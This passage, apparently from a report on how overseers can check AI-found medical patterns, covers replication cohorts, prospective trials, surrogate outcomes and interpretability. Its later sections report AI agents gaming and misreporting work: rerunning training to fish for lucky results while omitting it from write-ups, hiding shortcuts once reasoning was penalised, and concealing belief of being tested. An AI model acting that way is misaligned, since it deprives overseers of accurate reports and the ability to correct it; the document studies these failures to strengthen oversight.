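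The two sources nevertheless agreed closely about individual variants, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. But small errors can add up if they point the same way. Suppose a score uses 1,700 variants, and for each one GIANT overstates the height added by each copy of the version more common in the north by 0.1 millimetres. If each of those versions is 10 percentage points more common there, the errors will raise northerners' average predicted height by 3.4 centimetres relative to southerners', since everyone has two copies of the DNA at each site.

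The claim that these variants affect height has held up very well. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* describes a score built from 3,198 variants without UK Biobank data. The score explained 31.6% of the variation in height among 158,951 UK Biobank participants. A dataset that is good enough to establish which variants affect height may be too biased for comparing populations, so the overseer has to replicate the exact claim.

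The signal did not return in UK Biobank when Berg and colleagues left out the correction for ancestry, which suggests that the correction had not removed a real signal. Sohail and colleagues still found a weak sign of selection among the variants most strongly linked to height, but they were cautious about it because UK Biobank is not completely free of ancestry differences either.

### Choosing a cohort that breaks the link

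The overseer should list whatever might have produced the pattern, then look for cohorts in which it could not have done so.

| Suspected cause | A cohort that would test it | A cohort that might not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' blood spent longer in storage | Everyone gave blood on the same schedule, before any diagnosis | Another hospital that recruited healthy volunteers later |
| The machine drifted | Staff ran the samples in random order without knowing the diagnoses | New people, with the controls again run first |
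| The groups differ in ancestry | Brothers and sisters, or people from one region | A larger sample from the same mix of countries |
| The disease's treatment changed the blood | Patients who have not started treatment | Patients at another clinic who take the same drug |
| The processing code has a bug | Raw data that another team also processes with its own code | New samples run only through the same code |

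For the last of these, the frozen program still decides whether the claim passes, and the other team's code serves as an additional check.

A cohort in which the suspected confounder is linked to illness in the opposite direction is especially useful. If a hospital stored its healthy volunteers' blood for longer than its patients', a marker that detected only storage time would rank the volunteers as more likely to be ill, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5. A marker that still ranked the patients higher would be very hard to explain as a storage effect.

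A failed replication is hard to interpret if everything changed at once, as the ovarian cancer team's reply illustrates. A better first test uses a cohort that resembles the original population and has the same measurements but breaks the suspected link. If the pattern holds, the overseer can try other populations and instruments. Baggerly and colleagues recommend that laboratories run the same samples under both the old and new procedures whenever they change a protocol, to see whether the change alters the result.

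The overseer should also repeat the null comparisons in the new cohort. If random points do as well there as the chosen ones, the cohort cannot confirm that the chosen points are special. This check would have immediately revealed that problem in the August dataset.

An AI can quickly run a frozen program on every public dataset with the right measurements, but some of these datasets may include the same people. For example, a few of GIANT's participants were also in the large sibling study. The overseer, rather than the AI or its operators, should choose the cohorts and publish the list before any results arrive. Otherwise the operators could report only the cohorts in which the pattern held.

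### How large the cohort must be

The size of the replication cohort depends on what the replication has to rule out. By the standard approximation, a cohort of 32 people with the disease and 32 without gives an 80% chance of showing that a test with a true AUROC of 0.70 is better than guessing. That result is of little use if age alone, or a suspected artifact, could also produce an AUROC of 0.70.

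Suppose a replication has to show that a test's AUROC is above 0.70. If the true AUROC is 0.78, the figure Goodfire reported for its Alzheimer's formula, the replication needs about 130 people with the disease and 130 without to have an 80% chance of success. If the original score was inflated and the true AUROC is 0.74, it needs about 600 of each.

For a rare disease, the number of patients usually limits the test. *Diagnostic biomarkers in ovarian cancer* reports that the screening trial's comparison included over 75,000 women, but the marker studies had blood from only 118 who developed ovarian cancer. Adding healthy women helps a little but cannot make up for having so few cases.

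The number of sites matters too. A cohort of 2,000 people from one hospital gives a precise result, but only for that hospital's way of handling blood. Ten hospitals with 200 people each would show whether the pattern depends on local practices, especially if the researchers report a separate score for each hospital. A pattern that works at nine hospitals but fails at the only one that randomised its samples deserves suspicion, even if the combined score is excellent.

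### What a failed replication means

A claim may fail to replicate because it is false, because the replication was too small, or because the pattern holds only in the population where the AI found it. A failure is stronger evidence against the claim when the replication is larger, because larger replications have more power to detect a real pattern. Suppose the overseer initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a failure lowers this probability to 17%. With a power of 0.4 and the same false-positive rate, a failure lowers it only to 39%.

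The confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. If the claim is a score of at least 0.70, a score of 0.60 in 25 people has an interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.83, which is too wide to confirm or refute it. In 400 people, half of them ill, the interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.66, which refutes the claim, although the test may have detected a weak pattern.

A real effect that was exaggerated at first will usually shrink in a large new sample but keep its direction. If many parts of a signature reverse, as 13 of Zhu's 18 points did, chance or differences in processing become more likely explanations. A reversal can also be real if the populations differ, for example in which neighbouring genetic variants people inherit together.

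Researchers can check whether a pattern holds only in its original population by testing new people from that population alongside the people in whom it failed, using the same laboratory and procedures for both groups. If the pattern holds only in the original population, and the difference between the groups is larger than chance would explain, the pattern may be real but narrower than the AI reported. If it fails in both, the original finding was probably a fluke or an artifact of the earlier procedures. The ovarian markers that worked near diagnosis but weakened in older samples are an example of a narrower pattern.

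People can rescue any claim that fails to replicate by pointing to some difference between the cohorts, as supporters of the depression genes did for years. The overseer can limit this by requiring a list, before the test, of the populations and procedures the claim covers. If someone narrows the claim after a failure, the overseer should treat it as a new claim and test it on people whose data did not suggest the change.

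## Testing predictions and interventions prospectively

Outcomes from existing cohorts, even independent ones, may already be in the AI's training data. A prospective test rules this out because researchers record the prediction before the outcomes exist. For the same reason, nobody can have picked a cut-off to fit the outcomes. To test Goodfire's fragment-length formula this way, a memory clinic could take blood from people with early memory loss, deposit their scores with a custodian and wait three years to learn who develops Alzheimer's.

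Testing a model on future outcomes does not expose every error. If the doctor who makes the diagnosis sees the score, it can influence the diagnosis, so the clinic has to hide the score from the doctor. A shortcut keeps working for as long as its cause persists. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a model that recognises only the hospital will also predict next year's diagnoses if most of the ill people still go to the same hospital. A feature that reveals what a doctor already suspects, such as an order for antibiotics, also keeps predicting the diagnosis.

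Prospective tests differ in what they let an overseer conclude.

| Test | Procedure | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Blind prediction | Someone records the predictions before the AI or its operators can know the outcomes | The pattern predicts new cases |
| Silent running | The program scores real patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores | The tool predicts in this hospital, with its delays and gaps in the data |
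| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' doctors see the score, or which patients get the treatment | Acting on the pattern improves the outcome |

A pattern can predict very well and still not help patients, for example if the people it flags have an untreatable disease.

### Blind prediction

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest for programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose unpublished structures they have measured or soon will. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the protein the program put in roughly the right place.

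In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Nobody could follow how the network arrived at a structure, but biologists took its predictions seriously, largely because it had done well on proteins whose structures it could not have seen.

CASP relies partly on secrecy, because laboratories have already determined some of the structures. A bigger limitation is that a new protein may closely resemble an old one. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested this in 2024 on proteins that switch between two shapes. Versions of AlphaFold succeeded on 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data, but on only one of seven that were not. Seven proteins are too few to settle much, because a program with a true success rate of 35% would get one or none right about 23% of the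 time.

In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 structures of small molecules attached to proteins, all released after the training cutoff of the programs they tested. The programs did much worse on structures unlike those in their training data, and the researchers concluded that the programs had largely memorised how molecules attach. A later release date guarantees that the exact answer was not in the training data, but a near copy may have been. An overseer should therefore ask for a separate score on the cases that least resemble the training data.

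### Running silently in a hospital

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

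Much of the gap came from what counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model judged that way gets credit for flagging sepsis that a clinician has already recognized. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Their result was not limited to one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases, although results varied widely between sites.

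In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

Live use still revealed problems that an AUROC does not show. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour, before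 a blood count was available and before the model could give a reliable score.

The hospitals showed doctors only the new model's alerts and calculated the old model's scores without displaying them. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's was higher at every site. But this comparison may overstate the new model's advantage. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both.

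Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would have met the definition of sepsis without the alerts. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 others whose organs are failing for a different reason, 250 patients meet the definition. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20% to 25%, although the model is no better at detecting sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small, but the old model's alerts could already have been inflating the earlier rates. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

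It is easiest to test a tool silently before anyone depends on it. Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) describes a study in which researchers first ran an AI silently on eye scans to detect diabetic swelling of the retina. After it proved accurate, they ran a randomised trial, which confirmed that using the AI did not unacceptably increase the number of patients referred by mistake.

### Trials of acting on a pattern

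Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Taiwan of an AI that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Cardiologists cannot read that risk off the tracing themselves. The trial covered 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors and randomly assigned each patient to a group whose doctors would receive the AI's report, with a warning if the risk was high, or to a group whose doctors would not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that 3.6% of patients in the first group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the second.

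If the groups were equal in size, that is about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% interval roughly 1 to 13). Most of the reduction was among patients whose tracings the AI had classed as high risk. Their death rate was about 31% lower with alerts (interval 10% to 47%). A real effect should appear in this group, because doctors received warnings only about these patients.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 0.2% of the high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the other group. This twelvefold difference is hard to take at face value and probably rests on few deaths. The review also notes that several of the trial's authors declared that they benefit financially from the system.

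The trial is good evidence that these alerts helped these patients, and nobody needed to understand the network to obtain that evidence. The trial does not show how much the pattern itself contributed, because any alert makes a doctor look again, and warnings based on age and blood pressure might have saved as many people. A third group, whose doctors receive alerts from a simple formula, would show whether the network's pattern adds anything and how much.

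Another trial shows how a sound prediction could fail to help. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested an AI that reads ECGs to find patients whose hearts pump out too little blood with each beat. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients when they received the AI's results and 17.3% when they did not. Death rates were also almost identical, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Since the AI's results did not lead doctors to order more scans, the trial could hardly show whether more scans would save lives. An overseer should therefore record what doctors did with a prediction as well as what happened to the patients.

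### A cancer test that predicts without the hoped-for benefit

Galleri, a blood test from the company Grail, looks for a signal that many types of cancer share. In England's NHS-Galleri trial, 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 gave blood at the start and again after one and two years. Researchers randomly selected whose blood would be tested.

Vennells (2026), in *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that the test gave a false alarm to fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer, and that about half of those who tested positive had cancer. But the test found only about a third of the cancers. In round figures, out of every 1,000 people tested, 10 tested positive and 5 of those had cancer, while about 10 others had a cancer the test missed.

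The trial's main goal was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, when they are harder to cure, and the researchers hoped for a 20% drop. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that the tested group had 3% more, a difference that chance could explain. Stage 4 diagnoses alone were 14% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The combined total did not fall, so some cancers may have been found at stage 3 instead of stage 4. Doctors also found more early cancers in the tested group, and fewer people were diagnosed in an emergency.

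People disagreed about the results. The trial's website, NHS-Galleri, headlined the fall in stage 4 cancers but also quoted one of the chief investigators saying the trial had missed its main goal. An editorial in the journal that published the results said the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no.'" McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration were split and that one changed his vote twice. Because the researchers registered the main goal in advance, the overseer at least knows which result was supposed to decide the matter.

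A trial can also miss harm to people outside the tested group. epocrates describes a study that linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis in participating regions, probably because positive results created extra work for clinics. Such delays affect both tested and untested people, so comparing the two groups would not reveal them.

### What a drug trial tests

Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a cause of lung scarring, and then to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks it. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, this scarring gradually reduces forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In a phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams a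 day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

The winner's curse has probably inflated that gain, because each of the four groups had about 18 patients and any of the three doses could have done best. The trial was meant to check safety and tolerability. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the drug was tolerable, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

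Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), describes the design. Doctors at 47 centres plan to enrol 320 patients and compare the yearly decline in lung capacity over 52 weeks between patients taking the drug and patients taking a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors will know who is taking which.

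If rentosertib succeeds, patients will have a useful drug, but the AI's claim that TNIK drives the scarring will have only indirect support, because the drug might work by blocking some other protein. In the phase 2a trial, blood levels of two proteins associated with scarring also fell. That is consistent with the claim, but also with the drug reducing scarring by another route.

A failure is even weaker evidence about the pattern. Verge Genomics used AI on patient tissue to choose a drug target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and its drug failed in an early trial. The target may have been wrong, but the drug may also have reached too little of the nervous system, or the patients may already have been too ill to benefit.

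Suppose an overseer gives an AI's claim about a drug target a 30% chance of being right. If the claim is right, a drug aimed at the target has a 40% chance of working, and if it is wrong, the drug has a 5% chance of working for some other reason. A successful trial raises the probability that the claim is right to 77%, while a failed one lowers it only to 21%.

After the trial failed, Verge renamed itself Verge Labs and built an AI model that, the company says, will help trials enrol patients with the right disease biology. This implies that the trial failed because it included the wrong patients, which is plausible because ALS varies a great deal. But this is a new claim, so before another trial begins, Verge would have to name the patients it expects to benefit. A more direct test of any target would measure whether the drug blocked it in each patient, and whether the patients whose target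 was blocked improved most.

### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it appears sooner. For example, a trial might count cases of late-stage cancer instead of deaths from cancer, or measure lung capacity instead of survival in patients with scarred lungs. Surrogates make trials much shorter, but an intervention based on a pattern can change the surrogate without changing the outcome that matters.

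The best-known failure involved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with such heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, researchers enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Of 755 patients who took one of two drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Irregular heartbeats did predict a higher risk of death, but treating them with these drugs raised that risk further.

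In cancer screening, how well a reduction in late-stage cancer predicts a reduction in deaths depends on the type of cancer. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* covers an analysis of five cancers for which earlier trials had measured both. A test for many cancers also finds types for which nobody has such data, so a total reduction in late-stage cancer cannot be converted into lives saved. Grail, which makes one of these tests, stands by its choice of late-stage cancer as an outcome.

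Even a favourable result from the NHS-Galleri trial might have been hard to interpret. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* modelled the trial's possible results before they came out. The modelled reduction in late-stage cancer, the surrogate for deaths, ranged from 6% to 23%, while the matching reduction in cancer deaths over five years was only 6% to 9%. A reduction in late-stage cancer almost four times as large could therefore have meant only slightly fewer deaths.

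Some surrogate measures can improve even when no patient benefits. If a cancer that will kill someone at 70 is diagnosed from symptoms at 68, the person survives two years after diagnosis. A test that finds it at 66 doubles that survival to four years, even if the person still dies at 70. The share of cancers diagnosed at a late stage can mislead too. If 40 of 100 cancers are late-stage and a test finds 60 more that would never have caused harm, the share falls from 40% to 25%, but the same 40 people still have late-stage cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial avoided this problem by comparing the number of late-stage cancers in its two groups.

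These traps matter more when an AI searches for whatever improves a measured outcome, because changing the surrogate alone is often easier than changing the outcome it stands for. Before accepting a surrogate, an overseer should ask for several past trials in which treatments of the same kind changed both, and check how much each changed. A trial can also report its surrogate early and keep following the patients. In one of the Taiwanese ECG trials, AI alerts cut the median time from arrival to reopening a blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. Doctors have good reason to think that faster treatment saves heart muscle, so a hospital might reasonably adopt the alerts while it waits for figures on deaths.

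### Predictions that change the outcome

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its accuracy no longer reliably shows whether it is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people dying of cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients treatment that won't help them, so it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

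In an invented example, the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours are alive after six months, and a model that predicts survival from growth rate has an AUROC of 0.60. After the hospital stops treating fast tumours, only 20 of those patients survive. The model's AUROC rises to 0.71, even though 20 more patients have died.

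A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would die without treatment, which gives the model an AUROC of 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk patients and halve their deaths, the AUROC falls to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off the model, even though using it had saved 20 lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then the outcomes at each level of risk have not changed, either because doctors are treating patients as they did before or because the change in treatment makes no difference. The proofs assume a simple setting in which doctors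 previously treated everyone or no one, but the warning about accuracy applies more widely.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw life support, the death counts as a success for the model even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats such cases as a separate problem because nobody can learn from them whether the prediction was right.

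The remedy is to compare patients whose doctors have the model with patients whose doctors do not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other caregivers instead of individual patients, since doctors who learn from the model's warnings may change how they treat all their patients. They also criticise US and European regulators' guidance for concentrating on predictive performance after a model enters use. Where it is safe, a hospital could keep hiding the score for a small random share of patients to preserve a fair comparison for as long as the model is in use.

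### Rare and irreversible harms

A trial large enough to show a benefit can still be too small to rule out a rare harm. By the rule of three, if no one is harmed in n independent cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. The rule follows because the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of harm in each case. This chance equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n.

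To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000, a trial needs 30,000 participants, none of whom experience it. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial take the drug and none suffer liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 53.

Thirty thousand is also optimistic, because a tool that is safe enough may still cause a harm during the trial by chance. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the tool has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm among 30,000 people and so failing the test. Allowing for one harm raises the requirement to about 47,400 people, and a tool with that true rate would then pass 92% of the time.

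The calculation assumes that any harm the tool causes can be clearly attributed to it, but many harms also happen without the tool. If 10 in 10,000 patients die unexpectedly under normal care and the tool raises that to 11, a randomised trial needs about 1.65 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No hospital can run such a trial before adopting a tool. An overseer can only limit the damage, by investigating individual deaths, watching for harm as more people use the tool, and making the tool easy to switch off.

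The rule of three also applies only to the conditions in the trial. Thirty thousand error-free cases from an ordinary year are weak evidence of how a model will behave during an epidemic, or of how an AI will behave outside tests if it can tell when someone is testing it and acts differently then.

Trials that risk irreversible harm need to proceed in smaller steps. Suppose an AI reports a blood pattern that identifies kidney transplant patients who can safely stop taking anti-rejection drugs. If the claim is wrong, patients could lose their kidneys. Doctors could start with 30 volunteers under close observation. If none lost a kidney, the upper bound on the rate of loss would be about 10%. Continuing to 300 and then 3,000 volunteers without a loss would lower the bound to about 1% and then 0.1%. If the true rate were 10%, about three of the first 30 would lose a kidney and the trial would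 stop, whereas a trial that enrolled all 3,000 at once would harm about 300.

### Slow outcomes and changing patients

Some predictions take too long to test prospectively. A marker that is supposed to reveal Alzheimer's in people aged 50 might need 20 years of follow-up. The NHS-Galleri researchers followed people for a median of 17 months after the third blood sample. Levin-Scherz notes that the study was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

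Studying people at higher risk shortens the wait, because a test's precision depends mostly on how many of them develop the disease. If 1% of a group develop it each year, about 100 of 1,000 people will have it after ten years. If 10% do, as might happen among people with early memory problems, it will take about one year to reach 100 cases. But the result will then apply only to people with early memory problems, and a claim about healthy 50-year-olds will remain untested.

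Testing predictions on stored blood also saves time, as it did for the ovarian cancer markers. But the outcomes already exist, so the overseer has to make sure the AI has never seen them.

Patients and treatments also change before the results arrive, and a model in use can hide the change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them receives ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it because none of them would have been treated with it.

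A prospective result therefore applies to a particular period as well as a particular place. An overseer can give each approval an expiry date and require a new silent test before renewing it, or sooner if a hospital changes its equipment or treatment. A silent test cannot show how patients whom a model excludes from treatment would do if treated, because it only measures outcomes under the existing policy. Finding out requires offering the treatment to a few of them, ideally in a trial.

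### Choosing which claims to test

An overseer cannot test every claim prospectively, but can rank the claims by score. A claim's score is the chance that acting on it would help, multiplied by the benefit if it did, divided by the cost of the trial. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Chance that acting on it helps | Healthy years gained if it does | Cost of trial | Expected years per £1 million |
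|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from heart tracings that hospitals already take | 30% | 1,000 | £3 million | 100 |
| A blood test for a common cancer | 10% | 5,000 | £50 million | 10 |
| A new drug target | 5% | 20,000 | £200 million | 5 |

The drug target has the largest expected benefit, 1,000 healthy years, but it ranks last because its trial costs so much. Even rough figures can be enough to rank claims that differ this widely, though they should not be used to choose between two with similar results.

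A cheap test beforehand can change the order. Suppose a £1 million blind test on stored blood would pass 80% of the cancer tests that would help patients and 20% of those that would not. About 26% of claims would then go on to the full trial, cutting the average cost per claim from £50 million to £14 million. The expected benefit would fall from 500 healthy years to 400, but the return would nearly triple, to 29 years per £1 million. This is the main reason to run blind and silent tests before a randomised trial, even though neither can show that acting on a pattern helps.

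The chance in the second column should come from the track record of similar claims rather than the AI's stated confidence, because an AI that gains from having its claims tested has a reason to sound confident. The overseer should also skip any test whose result would not change a decision, such as a trial of a pattern that points to a treatment no hospital could afford.

Ranking also distorts the record of similar claims, because the overseer tests only the most promising ones and might not notice if the ranking is poor. The overseer could reserve perhaps one test in ten for claims drawn at random from the whole list. Most of those claims will fail, but the results give an unbiased estimate of how many of the AI's claims are real.

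## Weighing the AI's explanation and other AIs' critiques

Even if an overseer ranks an AI's claims well, most of them will go untested for a long time, and sometimes every available cohort may share the same artifact. In the meantime, the overseer has the AI's own explanation, whatever researchers can read from the model's internals, and other AIs' opinions.

An opinion is useful only if it is favourable more often for true claims than for false ones. Suppose 10% of an AI's claims are true. As in Colquhoun's example, passing one test with a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 threshold raises the probability that a claim is true to 64%. If the AI writes a confident report on 95% of its true claims and 80% of its false ones, a confident report raises that probability only to 12%.

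### The AI's own account

The research group Epoch AI gave two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method for language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a human-invented method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

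The agents' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this and carried on. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its own reruns out.

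Owen and Bye do not know whether the agents meant to cheat. They also note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong. The agents described their mechanisms at length but did not mention that the mechanisms did little or already existed.

In that experiment, the agents made admissions in their working that they left out of their reports. An overseer can't count on finding such admissions, because training can remove them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

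As models improve, they may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Agents can be poor judges of their work even when they hide nothing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring failure was poor judgment about what counts as publishable research.

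The AI that found a pattern should not choose the test, hold the test data or calculate the score. It can still suggest tests, and its explanation is a good source of them. Suppose the AI attributes short DNA fragments in the blood to dying brain cells. If that is right, people who have just had a stroke should have more short fragments from brain cells too, and a laboratory could check this within weeks. Asking the AI again whether its explanation is right would add little, since the wording of a prompt can change an AI agent's verdict.

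### What Goodfire found inside Pleiades

Interpretability tools help an overseer understand a model without relying on what the model writes. Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, converts each DNA fragment into a list of numbers. A separate classifier combines the lists for all the relevant fragments in a blood sample into one prediction. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente needed to understand Pleiades because it had thousands of possible biomarkers to choose from and limited laboratory time.

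Goodfire began with probes, which are small models trained to read a single property from a larger model's internal numbers. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's length and its methylation, the chemical marks that earlier studies had tied to Alzheimer's. They recovered much less about where in the genome the fragment came from. A probe shows that a model contains information, but the classifier may not use it.

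To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to something recognisable. They then used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the prediction would change if each feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

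Next the researchers tested whether fragment length would work without Pleiades. They defined seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around one of the protein spools that package DNA. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome, which gave the 2,478 candidates. They then repeated their selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people in the training data and kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90 times. The formula that scored 0.78 on 25 people from another cohort uses these 11 candidates.

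The resampling protects against measures that look good because of one or two unusual people, but not against a peculiarity of the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Patients and controls were well matched for age and sex, which rules out both as confounders. When the researchers added methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from, the AUROC rose to 0.84, but with an interval from 0.66 to 0.97, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

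Two models can have the same AUROC and be right about different people, so a good score for the formula does not prove that it captures what Pleiades does. An overseer could test this by comparing the formula's scores with Pleiades's for each person, and by altering the fragment lengths in Pleiades's input to see how far its accuracy falls.

None of this settles whether fragment length only reflects how people collected the data, a caveat Goodfire itself raised. Prima Mente was still validating the markers in experiments when Goodfire described the project.

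Even so, the finding makes artifacts much easier to look for. When a tube of blood stands for hours, white blood cells break open and release DNA, mostly in long pieces. The researchers ranked each measure across the regions within each person, which cancels changes that affect all regions equally but not changes that affect some regions more than others. A laboratory could take blood from 30 healthy volunteers, process some tubes immediately and others after a day, and see whether the formula's score changes. The claim that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's would not have been enough on its own to design this experiment.

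### How far to trust the tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but Lindsey explains that it now concentrates on safety work that can bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have advanced faster. Anthropic bases some of its monitors on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from complete reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

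*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the translating tools. It uses two copies of the language model under study: one turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a description in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

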